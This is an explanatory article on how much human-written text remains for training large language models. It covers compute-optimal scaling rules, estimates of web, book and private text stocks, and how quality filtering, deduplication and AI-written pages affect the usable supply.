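# How much training data is left for scaling AI, and why the estimates are so uncertain

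## The argument that data could limit AI training

AI models learn from training data. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of this data has been text that people wrote, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. Developers have used more of it over time, and they have increased the computation in their largest training runs even faster, by roughly four times a year according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. People write new text at a far slower pace, so researchers have asked whether the supply of text will eventually limit the training of larger models.

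### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words or parts of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Developers of large models count their datasets in trillions of tokens.

The model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what output it computes from a given input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training starts with more or less random values and changes them a little at a time.

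The worry about running out of text is mainly about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, which uses most of the text. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a passage, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Post-training then uses examples, feedback and tasks to shape what the pretrained model does. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

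The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4, from 2023, probably took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computation. Given ten times the computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

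Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each size of model for several different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of computation. They also fixed nine budgets and varied the model's size within each, which traced a valley in the loss with the best size at the bottom. And they fitted a formula to all the results:

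L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as the loss from the part of language that nobody could predict, A/N^α as the loss added when the model is too small, and B/D^β as the loss added when there is too little data.

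All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. That meant training a model with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters on about 21 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with the 2020 work to its training settings, which were not adjusted for the length of each run and so made training on less data look worse than it was. They then tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

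Hoffmann's team acknowledged limits in the original work. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, and no run completed a full pass through its data, so the rule assumed a supply of fresh text. The published formula also contradicted the rule, implying about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a colored chart in the paper, refitted the formula and got about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% depending on how they were calculated, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count was used.

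The figure of 20 tokens per parameter holds up well for the models and data behind it, but is less secure elsewhere. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on newer, more heavily filtered web text, though again with no clear trend as computation grows. The best ratio also depends on the skill being measured. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that memorization keeps improving with fewer tokens per parameter, while reasoning peaks near 20. These results all indicate that data and parameters should grow together, but the figure of 20 is a convention, accurate to within about a factor of two for compute-optimal training.

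In practice, most developers overtrain, meaning they use many more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, to get a smaller model that costs less to run. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, looked at 257 models whose developers disclose both parameter and training token counts. Among conventional models, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. The ratio falls with size because overtraining a very large model is expensive. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, thought five times the optimal ratio was a reasonable guess for the largest models.

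### From tokens to computation

Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Roughly two of these go into computing the prediction and four into working out how to change the parameters. With C for the total computation,

C = 6ND

At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20. Putting that in gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

Chinchilla serves as a check. Its 1.4 trillion tokens give 5.9e23 FLOP, close to the 5.76e23 that Hoffmann and colleagues state for Gopher's budget.

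The computation that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, because the model grows along with the dataset. Ten times the data therefore supports 100 times the computation. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning when it calculates that 30 times more data would allow 900 times more computation. Errors are squared too, so anyone who is wrong about the data supply by a factor of 10 will be wrong about the largest worthwhile training run by a factor of 100.

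The formula can also be used to calculate how much data a planned run would need. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030. It considered four constraints: power, chips, data, and communication delays inside computing clusters. Data was the least certain of these. Dividing 2e29 by 0.3 and taking the square root gives about 820 trillion tokens, for a model of about 41 trillion parameters. The largest training sets publicly known at the time held about 15 trillion tokens.

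The number of tokens needed depends on the assumed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but estimates of supply vary by much more than this ratio changes the result. The same run would need about 580 trillion tokens at 10 tokens per parameter, and about 1.8 quadrillion at 100, the fivefold overtraining that Villalobos and colleagues considered.

### What counts as the supply

Estimates of how much data is left can disagree because they count different things. The raw stock is all the data of a given kind that exists, measured in tokens. The usable stock is the part that is good enough to help and that a developer can obtain and is allowed to use. The effective stock is the amount of unrepeated data that would help a model as much as training on the usable stock several times.

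An estimate of the data stock is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts raw, usable or effective tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the raw stock is 100 trillion tokens. If a quarter of these are usable, the usable stock is 25 trillion. If repeating those tokens is as useful as having three times as many, the effective stock is 75 trillion. By the formula above, the raw stock would support a training run of 3e27 FLOP, the usable stock 1.9e26 and the effective stock 1.7e27.

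AI could keep improving even if developers ran out of new text for pretraining. Better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to a 2024 estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite, and part of that gain comes from better use of data. For example, Huang and colleagues describe a recent change to model design that let small models, of up to 778 million parameters, reach the same loss with as little as about half the unique text. Post-training can also improve models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused it, but it makes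 it hard to equate AI progress with the growth of text datasets.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a data limit runs as follows.

1. The computation available for training keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which works out at more than three times a year. Not every leading model uses what is available: according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, for which the rule of 20 would ask for about 18 trillion tokens.

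2. Using more computation well requires more data. If computation grows fourfold in a year, C = 0.3 D² implies that the compute-optimal dataset doubles.

3. Usable human text grows slowly, and training runs will reach the end of it. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of text on the web at somewhere between 0 and 10% a year, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a figure of 3%. Against a demand that doubles every year, even a large error in the growth rate of the supply makes little difference. An error in the size of the present stock buys time, but not much, since a stock twice as large would last only about a year longer.

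4. Repeating text stretches the supply only so far. Once text is the constraint, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) observes, extra computation buys only further passes over the same tokens. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that each added pass did more damage than the one before, until the loss began to rise. Larger models suffered sooner.

5. Other media and model-made data do not fill the gap. This covers images, audio and video as well as synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or program produces. The premise needs more than the existence of some drawback in each. It needs all of them together to fall short of what growing computation could absorb.

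If all five hold, the supply of data limits pretraining, however many chips and power plants are built. With an effective stock of S tokens, the largest compute-optimal run is 0.3 S² FLOP, and computation beyond that brings smaller and smaller gains. Some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, think high-quality text, rather than computation, already limits pretraining.

The fitted formula gives a rough idea of such a ceiling. With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's limited number of parameters adds about 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds about 0.075, for a total of 0.156. A developer with a hundred times the computation and enough text would make both the model and the dataset ten times larger, reducing the total to about 0.069. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and repeating it added nothing, the total could not fall below 0.075, no matter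 how large the model was or how much computation it used.

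## How much human text exists

No one keeps a record of all the world's text, so researchers estimate the raw stock in two ways. A top-down count multiplies the number of items in one very large collection, such as the pages in a search engine's index, by the average amount of text in each. A bottom-up count adds up separate totals for books, web pages, messages and other kinds of writing. The estimates range from roughly 100 trillion tokens to more than 3,000 trillion. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each count includes, and much of the rest comes from uncertainty about the size of Google's index.

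### Pages multiplied by text per page

The best-known top-down estimate is for 2024 and comes from Villalobos and colleagues. They wanted the size of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and used Google's index as a stand-in. Their calculation is

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

where a byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one English letter. They estimated that the index contains 250 billion pages. For the average page they used statistics from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization that copies web pages in bulk and gives away the archive. This came to about 7,000 bytes of plain text, leaving out the code and scripts behind the page. At about 4 bytes per token, a page holds about 1,750 tokens, and 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion. The published figure is somewhat higher, 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation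 that drew each input from a range of plausible values.

The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, so the top is 16 times the bottom. The page count supplies most of that spread:

| Input | Central value | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 |
| Bytes of text per page | 7,000 | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1.3 |
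| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 | 2.5 |

If the three errors are independent, the page count accounts for about 87% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that are multiplied together. If Google published the exact size of its index, the top of the interval would be less than three times the bottom.

The number of bytes per token depends mainly on the kind of text. Villalobos and colleagues found 4.4 characters per token in English web pages and 2.1 in Chinese poetry, using GPT-4's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

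Page length looks less certain than their interval suggests. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023 and counted 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, or 1,200 per document. That is slightly below the lowest combination in the table, 6,100 bytes per page at 5 bytes per token, which gives 1,220. Extraction software may explain part of the difference, since some programs keep more of the menus and notices around a page's main text. At 1,200 tokens per page, 250 billion pages would hold 300 trillion tokens instead of 440 trillion, a small change compared with the factor of 12 in the number of pages.

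### Inferring the size of Google's index

Google does not publish the size of its index, but researchers can estimate it from the number of results Google reports for a search. Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016) illustrate this in *Estimating search engine index size variability*. If the word "are" appears on half the pages in a sample of 500,000 web pages, and a search engine reports 1 million pages containing "are", its index probably has about 2 million pages. One word would be unreliable, so they averaged the estimates from 28 words, from very common ones such as "and" to rare ones such as "reticular".

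They tested this method on collections of known size. The estimate was 1.3% too low for new pages from the web directory they had sampled, and 3.6% too high for the English Wikipedia. It was 126% too high for an archive of New York Times articles, which are much longer than the pages in the sample. The method evidently works well when the sample resembles the collection. But even for Wikipedia, estimates based on different words varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than half the average estimate.

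Villalobos and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 words and a newer sample of web pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion, and 95% of them fell between 100 and 1,200 billion. Their interval for the size of the index therefore describes how much the estimates varied from word to word. Averaging over 100 words would cancel most of that variation if the errors were independent, but it would not remove an error that shifted every estimate in the same direction. There are signs of such errors. For the same search terms, the programming interface they used reported about twice as many results as Google's ordinary search page. Search engines also tend to stop checking matching pages once they have found enough good ones, and then estimate how many remain.

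Van den Bosch and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index every day for almost nine years by searching for the same words. Their estimate was 1.96 billion pages on 24 November 2014 and 45.7 billion six weeks later. The web cannot have grown 23-fold in six weeks. Google announced 24 changes to its indexing or ranking systems over the nine years, and 20 of them coincided with a jump or drop in the estimate.

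De Kunder continued a version of the daily count on a website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*, until 15 January 2025, when Google made it too difficult to retrieve the numbers automatically. The last figure was at least 3.98 billion pages, but it may be wrong because it dates from the day data collection failed. Even the highest estimate from the nine-year series, 49.4 billion, is only a fifth of 250 billion. The doubling from the programming interface explains part of this fivefold gap, leaving a factor of about 2.5.

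Testimony from inside Google gives weak support to the larger numbers. In October 2023, at the US government's antitrust trial against the company, a government lawyer asked Pandurang Nayak, who worked on Google's search engine, whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak did not know the specific number but answered "maybe", and agreed that the number had come down for a time. The 400 billion figure is within the interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. At 1,750 tokens each, 400 billion documents would hold 700 trillion tokens.

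An estimate can't start from a count of every page on the web, because no such number exists. The Stanford NLP Group's *Index size and estimation* gives the example of Yahoo's website, which returned a valid page for any address a visitor made up and so had infinitely many pages. An index contains pages that a company thought worth listing, and the pages it leaves out would probably be of little use for training.

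### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a collection of web pages gathered since 2008 that anyone can download. Its size is much less uncertain than that of Google's index, which most developers cannot download. Many of the large public training datasets consist of text selected from Common Crawl. It now adds about one crawl a month, each with more than 2 billion pages.

The crawler returns to the same addresses, so it has copied far more pages than there are different ones. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023) gives 240 billion copies and 70 billion unique addresses. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 75 billion addresses with 1,750 tokens each, and so estimated 130 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 to 260 trillion. Li and colleagues counted 240 trillion because they included repeated copies of the same page. Their pages were also shorter, and at their 1,200 tokens per page, 75 billion addresses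 would hold only 90 trillion. Around 100 trillion tokens is therefore a reasonable figure for the raw text in Common Crawl without the repeat visits.

Common Crawl is a sample of the web, and its engineers have recently tried to estimate how large a sample. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris and Paris, 2026) compares successive crawls of the same part of the web, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose each crawl captures half of the reachable pages, and 80% of pages survive from one crawl to the next. Then 40% of the pages in one crawl should reappear in the next, 32% two crawls later and about 26% three crawls later. Both rates can be calculated from those percentages alone. Each percentage is 80% of the one before, which gives the survival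 rate, and 40% divided by 80% gives the share that each crawl captures. Applied to 15 crawls of German academic websites between 2013 and 2021, this method gave a coverage of about 46%.

The same calculation for the whole of Common Crawl could give a page count that does not depend on Google, but it is harder to do. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) tried it for domains, the names that identify websites, and found that a single survival rate did not fit the data. They got a better fit by assuming that every crawl captured a permanent core of about 40% of domains, while the rest came and went. Their result cannot be converted into a number of pages, because one domain may have a single page and another may have millions. The calculation also leaves out addresses the crawler cannot reach. Even one website's pages are hard to count, because the crawler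 visits unchanging pages less and less often, so the latest crawl contains only some of the pages Common Crawl has already collected (Common Crawl, 2026).

### How fast the stock grows

In the nine years of daily estimates, Google's index rose and fell but did not grow steadily. This surprised Villalobos and colleagues, because the number of internet users was rising by about 2% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They suggest three explanations:

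- Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages may do little more than replace lost ones.
- Google may keep its index at a fixed size to control costs, and drop poor pages when better ones appear.
- Google and Common Crawl may both favor Western websites, and so miss the growth in the regions where most new internet users live.

Nayak's testimony makes the second explanation plausible. He told the court that a company can improve an index by removing junk while keeping it the same size. If Google does this, a flat index gives little information about how much people write. The third explanation matters for the size of the stock as well as its growth. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while one outside group puts the English share of web content at 20%. If the lower share is right and the missing text is all in other languages, the total is 2.25 times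 as large.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed a growth rate of 0 to 10% a year as a compromise between several clues. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but they treated that as an upper bound because most traffic comes from people reading and watching. If new pages are replacing the ones lost to broken links, people may be adding something like 10% a year. Growth much faster than that would require each person to write more every year, but the number of tweets per Twitter user has stayed roughly constant.

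Common Crawl's archives offer a rough check on these rates. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 479 million addresses that the crawler had never visited, and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 700 million. At the average of these two figures, twelve crawls a year would add about 7 billion addresses, a little under 10% of the 75 billion in the archive in 2024. The web's true growth could be lower, because some of these pages are old ones that the crawler has only now found, and some pages already in the archive have since disappeared. It could also be higher, because the crawler can fetch only a limited number of new pages. The monthly crawls have shrunk from 2.42 billion pages in July 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*) to 2.14 billion in August 2026. Common Crawl attributes such changes to its supply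 of starting addresses, its rules for revisiting pages and problems in running the crawler.

At 7 billion new addresses a year, the archive should have about 90 billion by the end of 2026. Those pages would contain 110 to 160 trillion tokens, depending on which page length is right, a range still within the 2024 interval.

The indexed web would still hold 510 trillion tokens in 2030 if it didn't grow, and about 900 trillion if it grew 10% a year. Those figures differ by less than a factor of two, while the range of the 2024 estimate spans a factor of 16.

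### Text per internet user

To check their count of pages, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users. Using statistics from large online platforms, they estimated that about 5 billion users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 75 to 200 words per person per day. They then assumed that the average user had written the same amount in every earlier year, multiplied that amount by the number of users in each year, and added up the results.

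This gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, equivalent to about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate. The total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, most of which search engines cannot read, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web. Its interval is much narrower than the one for the indexed web, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy, because the calculation held writing per user constant and made no allowance for text that people or companies had deleted. Measuring how writing per user varied was beyond the scope of the study.

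They also estimated non-public text separately. For closed platforms, they estimated the amount of text on a few large sites and divided each amount by the site's share of web traffic. Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, gave a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens for all platforms. Reddit, which is public and was included as a check, gave only 140 trillion. They settled on an average of 760 trillion, which is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

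Instant messages added more than 1,000 trillion tokens, which may be an underestimate because of an arithmetic error. The paper converts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at its own rate of 0.8 words per token, the message would be about 7 tokens.

### Adding up the sources

A 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon takes the bottom-up approach and estimates each kind of text separately. For books, the blogger starts from Google's estimate of 130 million titles in 2010 and adds later ones, including self-published works, to reach about 180 million. At 90,000 words each, they contain about 21 trillion tokens.

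Books may be longer than that. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset of scanned volumes from Harvard Library, has between 248 and 311 billion tokens in 1.08 million volumes, depending on how software splits the text. That is an average of at least 230,000 tokens per volume, about twice the blogger's 120,000. If all the books ever published were as long as Harvard's, they would total 40 to 50 trillion tokens, at most about a tenth of the central estimate for the indexed web. The true total is likely lower, because university libraries probably hold longer books than the average self-published title.

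Other carefully written sources are smaller still. The blog post estimates about 1 trillion tokens for academic articles, 0.8 trillion for public computer code and 2.7 trillion for US federal court documents. Nearly all the rest of the public text is on the web, where the count is weakest. The web count starts with FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens of filtered English text from Common Crawl, and adds 18 trillion for other languages. The post then raises the total to between 60 and 160 trillion to include good web pages that Common Crawl has missed, using reasoning it calls "extremely crude".

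There is much more private text than public text. The blogger estimates that people send about 100 billion instant messages a day, averaging just under six words each. If companies store three quarters of these messages for three years, they hold about 650 trillion tokens. For email, the blogger starts with 350 billion messages a day and removes spam and extra copies sent to several recipients, which leaves 11 billion. At 50 words each and five years of storage, that makes about 1,200 trillion tokens. The storage times are guesses, and the totals are proportional to them, so if people kept email for ten years instead of five, the email total would be 2,400 trillion.

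Even these quantities are small compared with what people say aloud, very little of which is recorded. The same blogger estimates that people worldwide speak about 150 trillion tokens a day, more than the text of all the unique pages in Common Crawl.

### Where the two counts part

Placed side by side, the estimates are as follows, in trillions of tokens:

| Kind of text | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
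|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 510 (130 to 2,100), before filtering | 60 to 160, high quality only |
| Common Crawl | 130 (100 to 260) | at least 100 |
| Books | no separate estimate | 21 |
| Facebook | 100 | 140 |
| Twitter | 17 | 11 |
| Instant messages | more than 1,000 | 650 |
| Email | 625 written per year | 1,200 in storage |

The largest apparent disagreement, over web pages, arises mostly because the top-down figure is for raw text and the bottom-up figure is for text worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues thought that 10 to 40% of web text would survive filtering, which would reduce their 510 trillion to between about 50 and 200 trillion, very close to the blogger's range. But the blogger was guessing how much Common Crawl misses, so the agreement is not as reassuring as it would otherwise be.

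Some of the other agreement is partly due to luck. For Facebook, the blogger assumes that each user writes almost one post a day, with an average of 17.5 words. Villalobos and colleagues assume one post and five comments a month, with longer posts. The number of items per user differs by more than a factor of four, but the totals differ by less than half because other assumptions offset much of the gap.

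The top-down calculation estimates that people write 625 trillion unique tokens of email in a single year, while the bottom-up calculation puts the total at about 250 trillion. The paper assumes that 10% of all emails are unique and the blogger assumes about 3%, but neither percentage is based on a measurement.

Whether to include private text affects either count more than any other choice. Adding the blogger's figures for stored messages and email to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web gives about 2,400 trillion, nearly five times as much. That increase is slightly larger than the one from the middle of the interval for the indexed web to its top.

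## How much of that text can be used

Much of the raw stock is of little use for training. It includes advertisements, lists of keywords, garbled pages and many copies of the same text. Some of the best text is behind a paywall or under copyright, and most private text is off limits. Filtering for quality removes most of the public web. Access restrictions remove much less of it, but they apply mainly to its best part.

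### What makes text good

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of text. As a working definition, Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model. This definition cannot be used to count the good text in advance, because researchers can only find out which text is good by training on it, and the answer depends on the size of the model and the tests they choose.

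Nobody can train a separate model to test the usefulness of every web page, so dataset makers use classifiers, programs that score each page on how useful it is likely to be. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) calls this score "quality" and describes it as only a proxy for results on benchmarks, the standard tests for models.

Different classifiers choose different text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared three ways of picking the best tenth of the same web collection, and only 19% of the chosen documents were on all three lists. Two of the lists agreed on just 32% of documents, yet the models trained on them got nearly identical scores, so there is apparently more good text than any one classifier selects. Scores also depended on the kind of text targeted. Choosing pages that resembled GitHub code gave lower average scores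 than no selection, while choosing pages that resembled mathematics exercises gave clearly higher ones.

### Where the figure of 10 to 40% comes from

Villalobos and colleagues are 95% certain that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text (text with extra copies removed) without much loss of performance. They cite two main pieces of evidence, but neither leads directly to those numbers.

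*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Models trained on this text outperformed models trained on hand-picked collections. That result was evidence against ranking text by its source, the narrower idea of quality that Villalobos and colleagues used in their 2022 forecast. They report that the dataset's filters removed only about 30% of the text, which on its own would put the usable share well above 40%.

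In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) took 7.6 billion tokens from one web crawl, after simple rules had removed the worst pages, and measured how predictable each passage was to an existing language model. They then discarded the most and least predictable passages and trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on the rest. Training on the middle half improved predictions of new text by about 1% compared with training on everything. The middle 30% did nearly as well.

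Villalobos and colleagues get from a half to 10% by saying that ordinary filters had already cut the crawl to 20% of its original size. But Marion and colleagues describe the 20% as a random sample, which they took because training on more would have cost too much. The sample wasn't selected for quality, so the 10% at the bottom of the range seems to rest on a misreading.

The guess of 10 to 40% is still reasonable, because it lies between what a strict filter keeps and what a lenient one keeps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. About 28% of the tokens passed the English filter. The full RefinedWeb rules, which include that filter, kept 13% of the sample, or 46% of the English text. A much stricter method from Li and colleagues, which also removes duplicates, kept 2.1% of the sample,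 or 7% of the English text.

### How copies inflate the datasets

The published size of a dataset can be several times the amount of unique text in it. The best-documented case is FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 96 web crawls and removed adult sites, pages in other languages and repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens. They then compared short runs of words to flag documents that were at least 75% alike. When they kept only one copy of each document across all 96 crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained.

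They expected the smaller dataset to produce better models, but models trained on samples of it did hardly better than models trained on text full of copies. To find out why, they examined a crawl from 2013. They had deduplicated the crawls from newest to oldest, so this one had lost every page that also appeared in a later crawl, about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating it separately. The removed text produced the better model. The remaining text contained more advertisements, badly formatted text and incoherent lists of keywords.

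The team therefore removed copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. Further filters reduced this to the final 15 trillion. FineWeb still contains many pages several times over, and the pages that were copied most widely or stayed online longest appear most often. Educating Silicon estimates that it contains 3 to 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, and the lighter deduplication methods that Penedo and colleagues tried left between 2.9 and 5.6 trillion. Some of the repetition may be useful. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the method to other languages, reports that repeating documents according to how often they had been copied improves models, even in languages where deduplication makes little difference.

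Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, estimated how much different text several other English datasets contain. The table gives their figures along with those for FineWeb, in trillions of tokens:

| Dataset | Published size | Different text from the web |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 | 3 to 4 |
| FineWeb-Edu (the educational part of FineWeb) | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline (from Li and colleagues) | 3.8 | 1.0 |
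| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 |

The rest of Nemotron-CC is text that a model rewrote. Nemotron-CC has more than four times as much unique web text as DCLM-Baseline, but models trained on a trillion tokens, mostly from one dataset or the other, scored about the same on MMLU (53.0% and 53.4%). Su and colleagues found the additional text in the same source, Common Crawl. They combined three classifiers because two popular ones each found only about 10% of the high-quality text. They stopped applying simple rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly, since the rules had been discarding 18% of the good text. They also switched to a program that extracts more text from each page. Better processing alone can evidently increase the usable stock by a large factor.

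Deduplication can remove nearly as large a share of documents as quality filters do. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model whose developers published its training data, reports that filters cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion, and deduplication then left 9.7 billion.

Nemotron-CC provides a rough check on the 10 to 40% guess. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, so the same methods would yield roughly 10 trillion tokens across all languages. That is a tenth of Common Crawl's 100 trillion or so raw tokens, at the bottom of the range, even though Su and colleagues graded almost 30% of Nemotron-CC below medium quality. Part of the reason is that the guess applies to text with duplicates already removed, while the raw total excludes only repeat visits to the same address. Different addresses often have the same text, and removing these duplicates cut FineWeb from 36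 to 20 trillion tokens. A tenth of the indexed web would be about 50 trillion tokens.

### Why the best filter depends on computation

A strict filter leaves good text but not much of it. A small training run never gets through all of that text, so it loses nothing by excluding what the filter removed. A large run has to repeat the good text many times, and at some point new text of lower quality becomes more useful than another repetition.

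Researchers first measured this trade-off with models that match images to captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes an experiment with 128 million image-caption pairs, in which a popular filter kept the best 10%. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5% more accurate on average over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs more than 30 times.

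Language models may follow the same pattern even without repetition. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of an already cleaned collection to keep rose from 3% for a run of 1e20 FLOP to 30% at 1e23. The fitted formula is

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the computation in FLOP. Ten times the computation raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. At 4e25 FLOP, about twice the computation used for GPT-4, the formula reaches 100%, meaning no further filtering at all.

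That is far beyond the evidence, because the formula is based on models trained with no more than about 1e22 FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in similar experiments after allowing for random variation, and suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement. The trend is also much weaker for overtrained models, and most developers overtrain.

Mohri and colleagues make the boldest case against filtering. They trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text, repeating each as many times as their compute allowed. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better with at least four of the filters. They then added junk to the raw text, such as documents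 with their words in random order. The smallest model got worse, but the model with 330 million parameters eventually improved with up to four times as much junk as original text. They suggest that a large model can process bad text separately, without disrupting what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to do so.

The larger the collection, the more training it takes for raw text to outperform filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the 240 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl, and predict that raw text would outperform filtered text at around 1e30 FLOP. That is five times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch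 AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. The prediction is uncertain because the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection and probably had a much smaller share of duplicates.

Developers will probably keep removing repetitive and garbled pages this decade, but those with the largest budgets have reason to be less selective about the rest. That would move the usable share toward the top of the 10 to 40% range, at least before they remove copies. Because the same web contains more usable text for a large training run than for a small one, any estimate of the usable stock should include the size of run it applies to.

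### Pages written by AI

AI writes or edits a growing share of the new text on the web. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives, covering January 2021 to July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

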